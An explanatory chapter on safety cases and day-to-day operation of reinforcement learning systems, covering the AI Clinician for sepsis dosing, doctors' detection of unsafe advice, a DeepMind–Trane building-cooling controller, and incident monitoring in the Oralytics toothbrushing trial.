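Once a hazard analysis has identified the dangers, a safety case sets out the evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Researchers in London and York have built parts of such a case for the AI Clinician, an RL system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. A doctor decides whether to follow each recommendation, so patients' safety depends on how often the system makes mistakes and how often doctors notice them.

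### What a safety case contains

A safety case for a lift might have these four parts:

- *Claim.* The lift is acceptably safe for the people who use it.
- *Context.* It serves an eight-storey office block, and "acceptably safe" means no more than one injury in ten million trips.
- *Argument.* The worst hazard is a car that moves while people are boarding. A switch cuts power to the motor whenever the doors are open, so the car cannot move then, whatever the learned policy decides.
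- *Evidence.* Inspection records show that the switch worked in every monthly test.

Setting out the reasoning like this makes it easier to challenge. A critic could accept the evidence about the switch but point out that the argument ignores people trapped between floors. The case can also fail even if the lift stays the same. If a nursery moves into the building, the context the argument assumed is no longer correct, and someone has to check the argument again.

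### An argument for systems that keep learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose an outline for RL systems. A conventional safety case predicts how the system will behave and sets limits based on those predictions. This works poorly for a system that learns in use, so Bragg and Habli argue instead from the system's ability to change safely. Four claims support their main claim that the system is acceptably safe:

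- *Safe configuration.* The system's current behaviour is safe.
- *Safe reconfiguration.* When the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty, it introduces no new hazard.
- *Safe transition.* If it cannot change safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- *Fail-safe state.* In that state it provides at least minimum safety, even if it does less.

They leave the evidence for these claims to later work, so the outline is a template rather than a finished case. They also describe seven problems that could weaken it, three of which are partly social. People disagree about which values a system should serve. It is unclear whether a system is acceptable just because its benefits outweigh its risks. The reward also has to balance conflicting goods, such as privacy and a wider safety margin, and someone has to decide whether the people affected would accept the trade-off.

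The other four are more technical. Engineers need warning signs that appear before an accident, but these are hard to define for a policy that nobody fully understands. Tight limits on learning may stop the system from discovering the safest action. A system can only fail safe if it detects that something is wrong, and handing over control can be dangerous, as when a driver has to take over a car at high speed. Finally, a safety case may need to change as fast as the system does. Bragg and Habli consider letting the system update its own case, an idea they call highly contentious.

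All four supporting claims are about the system. The people around it appear only in the context, as users and stakeholders with values. This is a serious omission because the system gives advice, and the person who receives that advice is also the main safeguard against errors in it.

### Building the case during development

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, offer a more practical method. They adapt AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which suits models that learn from labelled examples. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and the evidence for it:

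1. *Scoping.* The team describes the system and its setting, and decides which safety requirements the RL component must meet.
2. *Safety requirements.* It translates these into terms that RL engineers can use, and notes which ones conflict with the system's main goal.
3. *Data management.* An RL system generates its own data as it acts, so the team writes a training plan and a test plan instead of collecting a dataset. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see.
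4. *Model learning.* The developers write the reward function, train one or more policies, test them and record their choices.
5. *Verification.* The separate team looks for situations in which the policy fails.
6. *Deployment.* The team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs the sequences of events that lead to errors.

If the policy fails a requirement at any stage, the team goes back to an earlier one.

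The worked example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones, which could damage the goods. Avoiding collisions also protects people, because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts the recovery crew at risk. The reward rises as the vehicle approaches its destination, with a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a penalty 100 times larger for a collision.

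| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Verifiers' tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of trials | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 trials and the verifiers' 500 random trials, but missed two of its three requirements in 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. This shows the value of a test the developers did not design. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans.

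Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score at least 60.2% in about one in twelve sets of 1,000 trials. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test result is an average across missions. If half the missions spent no time there and the other half spent 31 steps, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would exceed the limit.

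### How the AI Clinician works

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a vein to restore blood pressure and, if fluids are not enough, add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of hospital patients who develop septic shock die, and doctors still debate how to balance the two treatments.

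*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes an RL system for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses. The system sorts patients into groups with similar measurements and reconsiders treatment every four hours. It has 25 possible actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward is positive if the patient is alive after 90 days and negative if not.

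The system learned from records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions, which showed what doctors had done and what happened next, rather than by experimenting on patients. When the team applied the policy to 79,073 admissions from other American units, patients whose doctors had happened to give the recommended doses had the lowest death rate. That pattern is encouraging but does not show that the doses saved them. Doctors tend to depart from usual doses when a patient is unusually ill, and such patients are more likely to die whatever the dose.

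Jeter et al. (2019) soon challenged the work in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complaining that machine learning in healthcare had received relatively little oversight. The developers then published a more detailed account of the model in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

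### Four hazards and a new reward

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the original AMLAS method to the AI Clinician. With the help of expert clinicians, they defined four decisions that would probably give a patient far too much or too little of a drug. They then counted how often doctors had made these decisions in records covering 984,269 decision points:

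| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

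The AI Clinician recommended these decisions less often than doctors made them, though the difference for the third row was not statistically significant. The original reward depended only on survival, so Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error, and retrained the policy. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions in total. The original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

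This evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. The same team chose the four hazards, penalised them in training and used them to score the result, so some improvement was likely. The retrained policy could have become worse in ways the team did not measure, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure, a hazard the study leaves for future work. The comparison with doctors is also uncertain, because some of their "hazardous" decisions may have been right for patients who were otherwise fairly well, were dying, or needed high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage.

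A policy that is safer than past doctors may still not be acceptably safe. The retrained policy recommended a hazardous decision at 1.9% of decision points, and Festor and colleagues set no threshold for judging that figure. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and call for further tests in the setting where doctors would use the system.

### How doctors respond to the advice

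In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) ran a computer-based experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed both drugs for 16 patients. For some patients, the doctor had no help. For others, the screen showed other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

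The AI's advice changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with prescriptions for the same patients without help. Adding an explanation made no real difference. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 millilitres an hour, which was not statistically significant. Yet the doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at only 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5 on average, depending on seniority. Their attitude to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice, so a hospital cannot find out how much its doctors will rely on a system just by asking them.

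In a later experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch unsafe advice. They put 38 doctors in a mock intensive-care ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two. In one unsafe case, the advice was to increase vasopressors sharply for a patient who already had high blood pressure. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the experiment tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician.

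After each recommendation, the doctors decided whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the dose automatically. They stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script to try to persuade the doctor to accept the advice, and two junior doctors gave in.

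In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of these doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, about 960 times per case against 700 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose and very little to the four explanations beside it. The researchers found no sign that the explanations helped doctors spot the errors, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

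The 83% figure may be too high for a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was under time pressure, and the doctors knew the system had never been tested on current patients. A third of the advice was unsafe, which gave them reason to stay alert. In another study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

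False alarms matter too. If only 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe doses as in the experiment, they would stop about 17 unsafe doses and 284 safe ones. Only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. Doctors who noticed this might override the system less often and let more unsafe doses through.

### When a better policy lets more errors through

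An invented example shows how this could undo an improvement in the policy. A hospital's dosing policy makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, close to the rate at which the original AI Clinician recommended one of the four hazardous decisions. Doctors catch 60% of the errors. The hospital then installs a policy that makes 15 errors in 1,000, but doctors trust it more and catch only 30% of them.

| | Old policy | New policy |
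|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 decisions | 20 | 15 |
| Share that doctors catch | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 4.5 |
| Errors that reach patients | 8 | 10.5 |

The number of errors that reach patients is e × (1 − c), where e is the number of errors the policy makes and c is the share that doctors catch. The new policy makes 25% fewer errors than the old one, but 31% more errors reach patients because doctors catch a smaller share of them. The new policy would make patients safer than the old one only if doctors caught more than about 47% of its errors.

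Testing the policy alone measures e but not c, because no doctor takes part. The testers would run both policies on the same records, count 20 errors for the old policy and 15 for the new one, and correctly report that the new policy is better. The catch rate also depends on what doctors have learned to expect, so it may not fall until they have used the new policy for months. A simulation that included doctors could still miss the change if it covered only their first day with the new policy.

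The catch rate can also fall without any change in trust. Suppose 10 of the old policy's 20 errors are blatant and doctors catch 90% of them, while the other 10 are subtle and doctors catch 30%. They catch 12 of the 20, or 60%. If retraining removes five blatant errors, doctors catch 7.5 of the remaining 15, or 50%. The policy makes 25% fewer errors, but the number reaching patients falls only from 8 to 7.5.

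Festor and colleagues' new reward penalised fairly obvious overdoses and underdoses, which are probably the errors doctors are best at catching. Training against blatant errors still makes sense, because they may do more harm when doctors miss them. But a team could also test which errors doctors tend to miss and direct some of the training towards those.

### Tests on current patients

The AI Clinician's developers ran it in "shadow mode" in four intensive-care units across two groups of British hospitals. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for this study, called XP1. The doctors on duty would not receive the system's results, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The researchers instead showed batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians, as described in Veeva's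 *AI Clinician XP2*. A shadow test can show whether the software works with current records and whether its advice looks sensible, but not how the advice would change treatment.

The next study, XP2, was supposed to put the recommendations on a computer at the bedside. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the questions for doctors, including whether they would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if the dose were automatic. Their answers would help measure how much they rely on the system. To estimate how many errors doctors catch, someone would also have to judge which recommendations were wrong.

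No results from XP2 are readily available. A June 2026 copy of its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned enrolment of 64, a planned finish in June 2023 and a status of "unknown", with no update since February 2023. The study was observational, so its results could not have shown whether the system saves lives. The evidence for similar systems is also thin. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, finds that most evidence on AI-based approaches to fluids still comes from past records.

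### The doctor's place in the argument

Bragg and Habli's four claims help to show what a safety case for the AI Clinician has and what it lacks:

| Claim | Meaning for the AI Clinician | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe configuration | The current policy recommends acceptable doses. | Counts of four hazardous decisions in old records |
| Safe reconfiguration | Retraining introduces no new hazard. | Lower counts of the same four decisions |
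| Safe transition | The doctor notices bad advice and rejects it. | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses in a simulation. |
| Fail-safe state | The doctor treats the patient safely without the advice. | Doctors made hazardous decisions at 2.2% of points in the records. |

Regulators also want safe reconfiguration from the change control plans that manufacturers can submit for medical software. The last row is awkward because the fallback is slightly less safe than the policy on the study's own measure. But doctors have information that the software lacks. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that no electronic record captures. The system may recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

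A fuller safety case would add a claim about the doctor and the policy together, such as a limit on the number of harmful doses that reach patients. The hospital could check this by regularly testing doctors on simulated cases with planted errors. The safety case would also have to cover staffing. Junior doctors in the mock ward asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only when senior advice is available. A hospital that cut its senior cover at night could therefore invalidate the safety case without changing the software.

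### Bias in the argument and the evidence

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved. They start from the claim that it is safe, which makes it easy to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. SAFE-RL uses questions instead, partly because of this confirmation bias. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that work on the Nimrod's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

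A related objection is that a team can choose evidence to fit its claim. It might test only the hazards it has trained against, or report an average when the requirement sets a limit. This need not be dishonest, since a team naturally measures what it has been thinking about, but a diagram of claims and evidence can make the result look more complete than it is.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias comes from the people and would affect any other approval method. A written case at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. In AMLAS-RL, the hidden verification plan also makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, and in the delivery example it exposed a weakness that their own tests had missed. The same precautions would be useful in the safety cases proposed for training frontier AI models, which a later section covers.

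Independent verification helps only with errors that the second team can see. The verifiers in AMLAS-RL work from the same safety requirements as the developers, so a hazard missing from those requirements may be missing from both sets of tests. Readers can also overlook mistakes when a result matches their expectations. In Imrie and colleagues' paper, the formulas for the final check mix up the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash at least 60% of the time. The reported results suggest that this is only a slip in the write-up, but a reviewer looking for reasons to reject the case would be more likely to find it. A regulator could therefore pay one reviewer to argue that the system is unsafe and require the developer to answer that argument before release.

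## Building cooling and a dental-health trial: running a learning controller day to day

A safety case is an argument, made before deployment, that a system will be safe. Two teams have published what happened after they deployed their RL systems, including what broke and who fixed it. One system chose settings for the cooling plants of large buildings, and the other decided when to send people messages about brushing their teeth. Both kept learning from data gathered during use, so the teams could not approve a final version and leave it alone.

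### How the cooling controller worked

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool the water; pumps move it around the building; and cooling towers release the heat outside. A rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations (SOO) normally selects which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, such as a water temperature of 44°F (about 7°C).

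*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL policy that recommended cooling settings at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system. Every five minutes, the policy read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps in use.

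The reward was the plant's energy use with a minus sign in front. A plant that was switched off would earn the highest possible reward, so the team had to protect the occupants' comfort through constraints. At each step, the software generated up to about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements over the next 15 minutes. For a measurement with an upper limit u, a combination survived only if

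μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the ten networks, and α was set to 1. If the limit is 45°F, a prediction of 44.4°F with a spread of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.9. The same prediction with a spread of 0.8 fails. The policy therefore keeps further from a limit when the networks disagree.

The policy usually picked the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cases it tried a promising alternative to gather new data, so it was experimenting, within limits, on occupied buildings. The software retrained the networks every day.

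### Turning a manager's judgement into constraints

Facility managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never needed to list every possible problem in advance in a form that software could use. Luo and colleagues arrived at 59 constraints on the policy's actions and 24 on measurements after many discussions with the managers and with Trane. The software removed any action that broke an action constraint, so the policy could not violate those. The policy could violate a measurement constraint if the forecast was wrong, and the managers tolerated small violations.

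The first list of constraints needed a lot of correction. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the policy with no allowed action. When engineers compared the policy's decisions with the SOO's, they found that the SOO was taking useful actions that the policy was not allowed to take. Some constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. The engineers and Trane relaxed these constraints during the project. Changing a constraint in this way can alter a system's behaviour as much as changing its reward, so it would belong in the log of a Reward Report.

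Luo and colleagues defined the horizon with a fixed look-ahead period instead of a discount factor, partly because managers would find it easier to understand.

Engineers wrote rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned model. They did this because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, while the model's horizon was only 15 minutes.

### How control returned to the ordinary system

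The SOO ran each plant by default, and the RL policy's recommendations took effect only after the operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the SOO automatically if the policy broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. The RL team and Trane could each turn the policy off if they were uncomfortable with a recommendation, without having to prove it wrong. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the policy could resume.

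This arrangement made the system easier to stop than to restart and avoided the gap in authority that Carlucci and colleagues found in published AI safety documents.

The team alternated the two controllers daily to compare them. This gave the experiment another advantage that a permanent installation might lack, because the SOO regularly ran the plant and a fault in it would probably have come to light. If an RL policy ran the plant for a year, engineers might replace a pump and forget to update the SOO. Operators would then discover the problem only when they needed the SOO as a fallback.

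### What went wrong on site

Many of the problems were in the data. Some sensors had missing readings, physically impossible values or sudden jumps, and others kept repeating the same value. Some sensors reported in different units from the constraints that used them. The team wrote a checklist from its experience at the first site, which made checking the data at the second much quicker. Once the policy was running, automatic checks caught many data faults. Engineers found others only by watching closely or after the policy had lost control of the plant.

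One of the policy's successes also shows how maintenance can become a safety issue. The main water supply had a limit of 45°F, but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor was correct. If that sensor was reading too low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could also cause trouble, because the same setting would then produce water at 47°F until the policy adapted or control was taken from it. Maintenance staff would therefore need to tell the RL team about recalibrations, which previously concerned only them.

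The learning algorithm itself had a serious fault. Most of the historical data came from the SOO, which rarely varied its actions, so a network could learn to predict energy use well from the weather and the building's cooling needs alone. Its predictions then hardly changed with the proposed action, which made it of little use for choosing between actions.

The engineers exposed the fault with tests based on their knowledge of cooling plants. For example, they changed the number of chillers from two to one when little cooling was needed, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. The combined score on these tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team gave the networks fewer and more relevant inputs, and accepted some loss of ordinary prediction accuracy. A manager who approved models by prediction accuracy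 alone would therefore have chosen the faulty one. The team also stopped training on the SOO's data, even though the SOO had generated about ten times as much data as the policy.

### Energy savings and later deployments

Each experiment lasted three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling needs, and left out the first two hours after each handover. They measured energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assigns the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building.

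The comparison was careful but has limits. The engineers fixed software during the test, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the plant was busy. Trane had tuned the SOO beforehand, so an average plant might save more. The companies that built the system also measured the result, and they do not report how often control returned to the SOO. The 2026 survey classes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL, for lack of a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one Google used there, but their account is brief and comes from the companies that built the system.

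Other operators and researchers have since reported energy savings. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that RL cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan et al. (2025) trained a policy on historical records and tested it for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. They report that it saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating constraints. But they say most data centres still use simpler controllers that operators tune by hand.

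A less successful test appears in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026). The RL controller beat the ordinary rules in a 90-day simulation but did worse in a three-day test on the real system:

| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents or equivalent per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
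| Deviation in supply (kelvin) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Three days is too short to settle which controller is better, but the team had calibrated its simulator, and the supply deviation was more than three times as large under RL as under the rules. The policy also left one of the heat and power units completely idle, which the rules did not. The paper warns that operators may be less willing to accept such unfamiliar behaviour.

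Field tests remain uncommon. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the RL studies they reviewed tested RL in real buildings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, likewise finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the development of algorithms. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports the first comparison of RL with model predictive control, an established planning method, in an occupied house. That test lasted a month.

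Some newer systems are designed to reduce the need for specialists. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed controller for chilled-water valves that learns continuously on a device in the building. A second learned component estimates what would have happened without the controller, to show whether it helped. This could be useful to a building with no RL engineers, but an error in that estimate would mislead the owner about the savings.

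### A trial that staff could not keep adjusting

The cooling engineers could relax a constraint when it caused trouble, but the researchers behind Oralytics, a toothbrushing programme for people at risk of dental disease, had much less freedom. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the US National Institutes of Health requires the trials it funds to register their design in advance. If the team had kept changing the algorithm, other scientists could not have known exactly what treatment people received.

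The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each took part for 70 days, using an electric toothbrush that recorded brushing and an app that could show a prompt before the usual brushing time. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, based on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before.

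The reward was

R = Q − C

where Q is brushing quality in seconds and C is the cost of sending a prompt. C was zero when the algorithm sent nothing, and could be positive when someone had already received many prompts, because people may start to ignore them. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated one policy for all participants, using everyone's data.

The researchers kept the probability of sending each prompt between 20% and 80%. This preserved enough randomness for later analysis and limited the damage a bad policy could do. With 14 decisions a week, even the worst policy would average between 2.8 and 11.2 prompts a week.

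### Grading incidents before they happen

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, define "algorithm fidelity" as an algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and preserve the scientific value of the data. They sort incidents into three grades:

- *Red* incidents harm participants' experience or the value of the data. Examples are far too many prompts, or a failure to save essential records. They need immediate attention.
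- *Yellow* incidents reduce the algorithm's ability to learn or personalise its decisions. The software alerts the engineers at once, but they have more time to make repairs.
- *Green* incidents do no lasting harm if someone records them, because analysts can then allow for them.

Some incidents are yellow only because a fallback is ready. If the algorithm crashed and participants received no prompts at all, that would be red. Oralytics had three fallbacks:

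| Problem | Fallback |
|---|---|
| The app cannot get a new schedule of prompts. | It follows the last schedule it received. |
| The RL service cannot build a schedule properly. | It gives each prompt a 50% chance. |
| New data is missing or malformed. | The service stores what it has but leaves it out of the policy update. |

Every morning, the service prepared a 70-day schedule to support the first fallback. The schedule used current information for that day and partly outdated information for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. A participant who lost contact with the system would therefore keep receiving prompts, but they would become less personalised over time.

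These fallbacks suit the trial because an unnecessary toothbrushing prompt does little harm. A coin toss would be a poor fallback for a chiller and a far worse one for a sepsis drug.

### Why one fault can harm both people and data

Suppose one participant's toothbrush data wrongly shows that she has stopped brushing. The algorithm may send her prompts she does not need. On Sunday, it may also use the false data to update the policy that all participants share, so the others could get worse decisions. Leaving malformed data out of the update prevents this second effect, as long as the software recognises the data as malformed.

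The same fault can mislead researchers after the trial. To estimate the effect of prompts, analysts often weight each decision by one divided by its probability. A prompt sent by the 50% fallback should have a weight of 1/0.5, or 2. If the system wrongly records the normal policy's probability of 80% instead, the weight becomes 1.25. Enough errors like this could make prompts look more or less effective than they were.

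Accurate records also helped Trella and colleagues check whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. The results suggest that the algorithm had learned to favour evening prompts for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. A similar pattern for some morning prompts was probably due to chance, and without accurate records the researchers could have mistaken it for a real finding.

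### What broke during the trial

The published incident table lists seven faults. It dates some of the November and December entries to 2024, after the trial had ended. The dates below correct this apparent misprint.

| Date | Fault | Participants affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | The RL service could not read its database. | 1 |
| 16–17 November | The RL service went down. | 23 |
| 17 November | The RL service could not read its database. | 1 |
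| 25–30 November | The RL service could not get data on app use. | 1 |
| 15–16 December | The RL service could not get data on app use. | 1 |
| 24–25 January 2024 | The RL service went down. | 24 |
| 21 February | The RL service could not read its database. | 5 |

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, explain some of the causes. In late November, the RL service was sending more requests than another part of the system would accept, because the number of participants had grown. In December, the service received malformed data. Engineers restarted the service after each outage, and it was available again the next day. They had not found the cause of the database failures when the paper came out.

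A separate incident shows a weakness in the grading. Staff noticed on a dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The RL service was working correctly, but the main controller, which passes schedules to the app, had not waited long enough to receive them all, so it sent some participants blank schedules. The controller's engineers fixed this on the next business day.

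The team graded this incident green, although some participants may have missed prompts, which would normally count as red. This was apparently because the fault lay outside the RL algorithm, and Trella and colleagues limit algorithm fidelity to problems the algorithm directly causes or controls. But missing prompts affects a participant the same way whichever team's software is at fault. Grading incidents by their effect on participants, and recording the responsible team separately, would solve this problem.

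The largest loss of data is missing from the incident table. An engineering error caused the records of seven participants, 9% of the people in the trial, to be saved incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude all seven from their analysis of the algorithm. By comparison, training one shared policy instead of one for each person improved average brushing by only about 0.35 seconds in simulation.

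Some problems came from the trial's procedures. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that participants gave their usual brushing times at the start and that these times stayed fixed throughout. If someone began brushing earlier because of a new job, the prompt could arrive too late, even with the software working as designed. A later analysis, *SigmaScheduling* (2025), excluded three more participants because they had entered brushing times between midnight and 4 a.m., which corrupted their data. A check on the enrolment form might have prevented this.

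MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, had a more worrying communication failure. On its first day, staff removed several fraudulent participants but did not pass this change to the RL algorithm. The algorithm's participant list no longer matched the trial's, so some people received decisions meant for others. The engineers fixed this within a day. The same error would have had far worse consequences in a system that chose drug doses.

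### Who could intervene, and how quickly

In the cooling experiments, the building operator had clear authority to return to the old controller, and could do so without diagnosing the fault. In Oralytics, the software applied the fallbacks automatically, while people investigated and made repairs. Trial staff checked the number of prompts every day and contacted engineers if something looked wrong. The RL service and the app belonged to different teams, so the researchers recommend that teams agree before a trial who will document which problems. Such an agreement helped with the blank schedules, because staff knew to contact both engineering teams.

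Speed depended on whether the team had anticipated the fault:

| | Cooling | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Faults with an automatic check | The policy acted every five minutes and lost control after a serious violation. | Yellow incidents triggered an email at once. |
| Faults that people had to notice | Engineers found some sensor problems only through close monitoring. | Staff noticed blank schedules on a dashboard. |
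| Time to repair | Luo and colleagues give no figures. | The two outages and the blank schedules took about a day, but one data fault lasted six. |

A fault can trigger an alarm quickly and still take days to repair. The six-day fault began on the Saturday after Thanksgiving. The papers do not mention whether the holiday caused any delay, but an emailed alarm helps only if somebody is on duty to read it. Waiting may have been reasonable, since the fault affected one person and a fallback was in place.

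Oralytics staff also ran some of the most important checks, those for red incidents, by hand because the team had little time to build its monitoring software. The listed check for too many prompts was triggered only if a participant had received all 14 possible prompts in a week. The MiWaves team had more time, automated its checks and set the threshold at 80%. It also added a red check after the server twice ran short of memory, and the check later caught another shortage.

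### How many faults came from the learning algorithm

Five of the seven faults in the Oralytics table involved getting data from a database or another part of the system. The other two were outages of the RL service. The blank schedules and the badly saved records bring the total to nine known faults, seven of which involved moving or storing data. None of the nine is known to have come from the algorithm's learning rule.

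Weighting each fault by the number of people it affected and the days it lasted gives a different result. The seven faults in the table add up to 109 participant-days, about 2% of the trial, and the two outages account for 94 of these, or 86%. The seven participants with lost records represent another 490 participant-days. An organisation deciding where to spend money would want both kinds of count, because the most frequent fault may not be the one that affects the most participant-days.

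These figures may also understate problems with learning. Most of the yellow checks looked for failed requests and bad data, which software can easily recognise. No alarm went off when the policy made a poor choice. Trella and colleagues point out that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial. The lack of learning faults in the log is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

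Luo and colleagues did not publish a list of incidents, so there is no equivalent percentage for cooling. Their account does show that part of the problem was in the learning algorithm itself. It was insensitive to its own actions, which hurt performance, and better sensors would not have fixed this.

### How far the results generalise

Both projects had favourable conditions: a tolerable fallback, tight limits on what the policy could do, and developers who stayed involved while it ran. A landlord who buys a cooling controller may have only a support contract, and a dental clinic could not be expected to work out why a server had stopped responding.

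The samples are also small. Neither Oralytics nor MiWaves detected a case of the algorithm sending an unreasonable number of prompts. But with 79 participants, Oralytics would have had about a 5% chance of seeing no cases even if each participant's true risk were 3.7%. The cooling work covers two buildings for three months each, without a full summer or winter.

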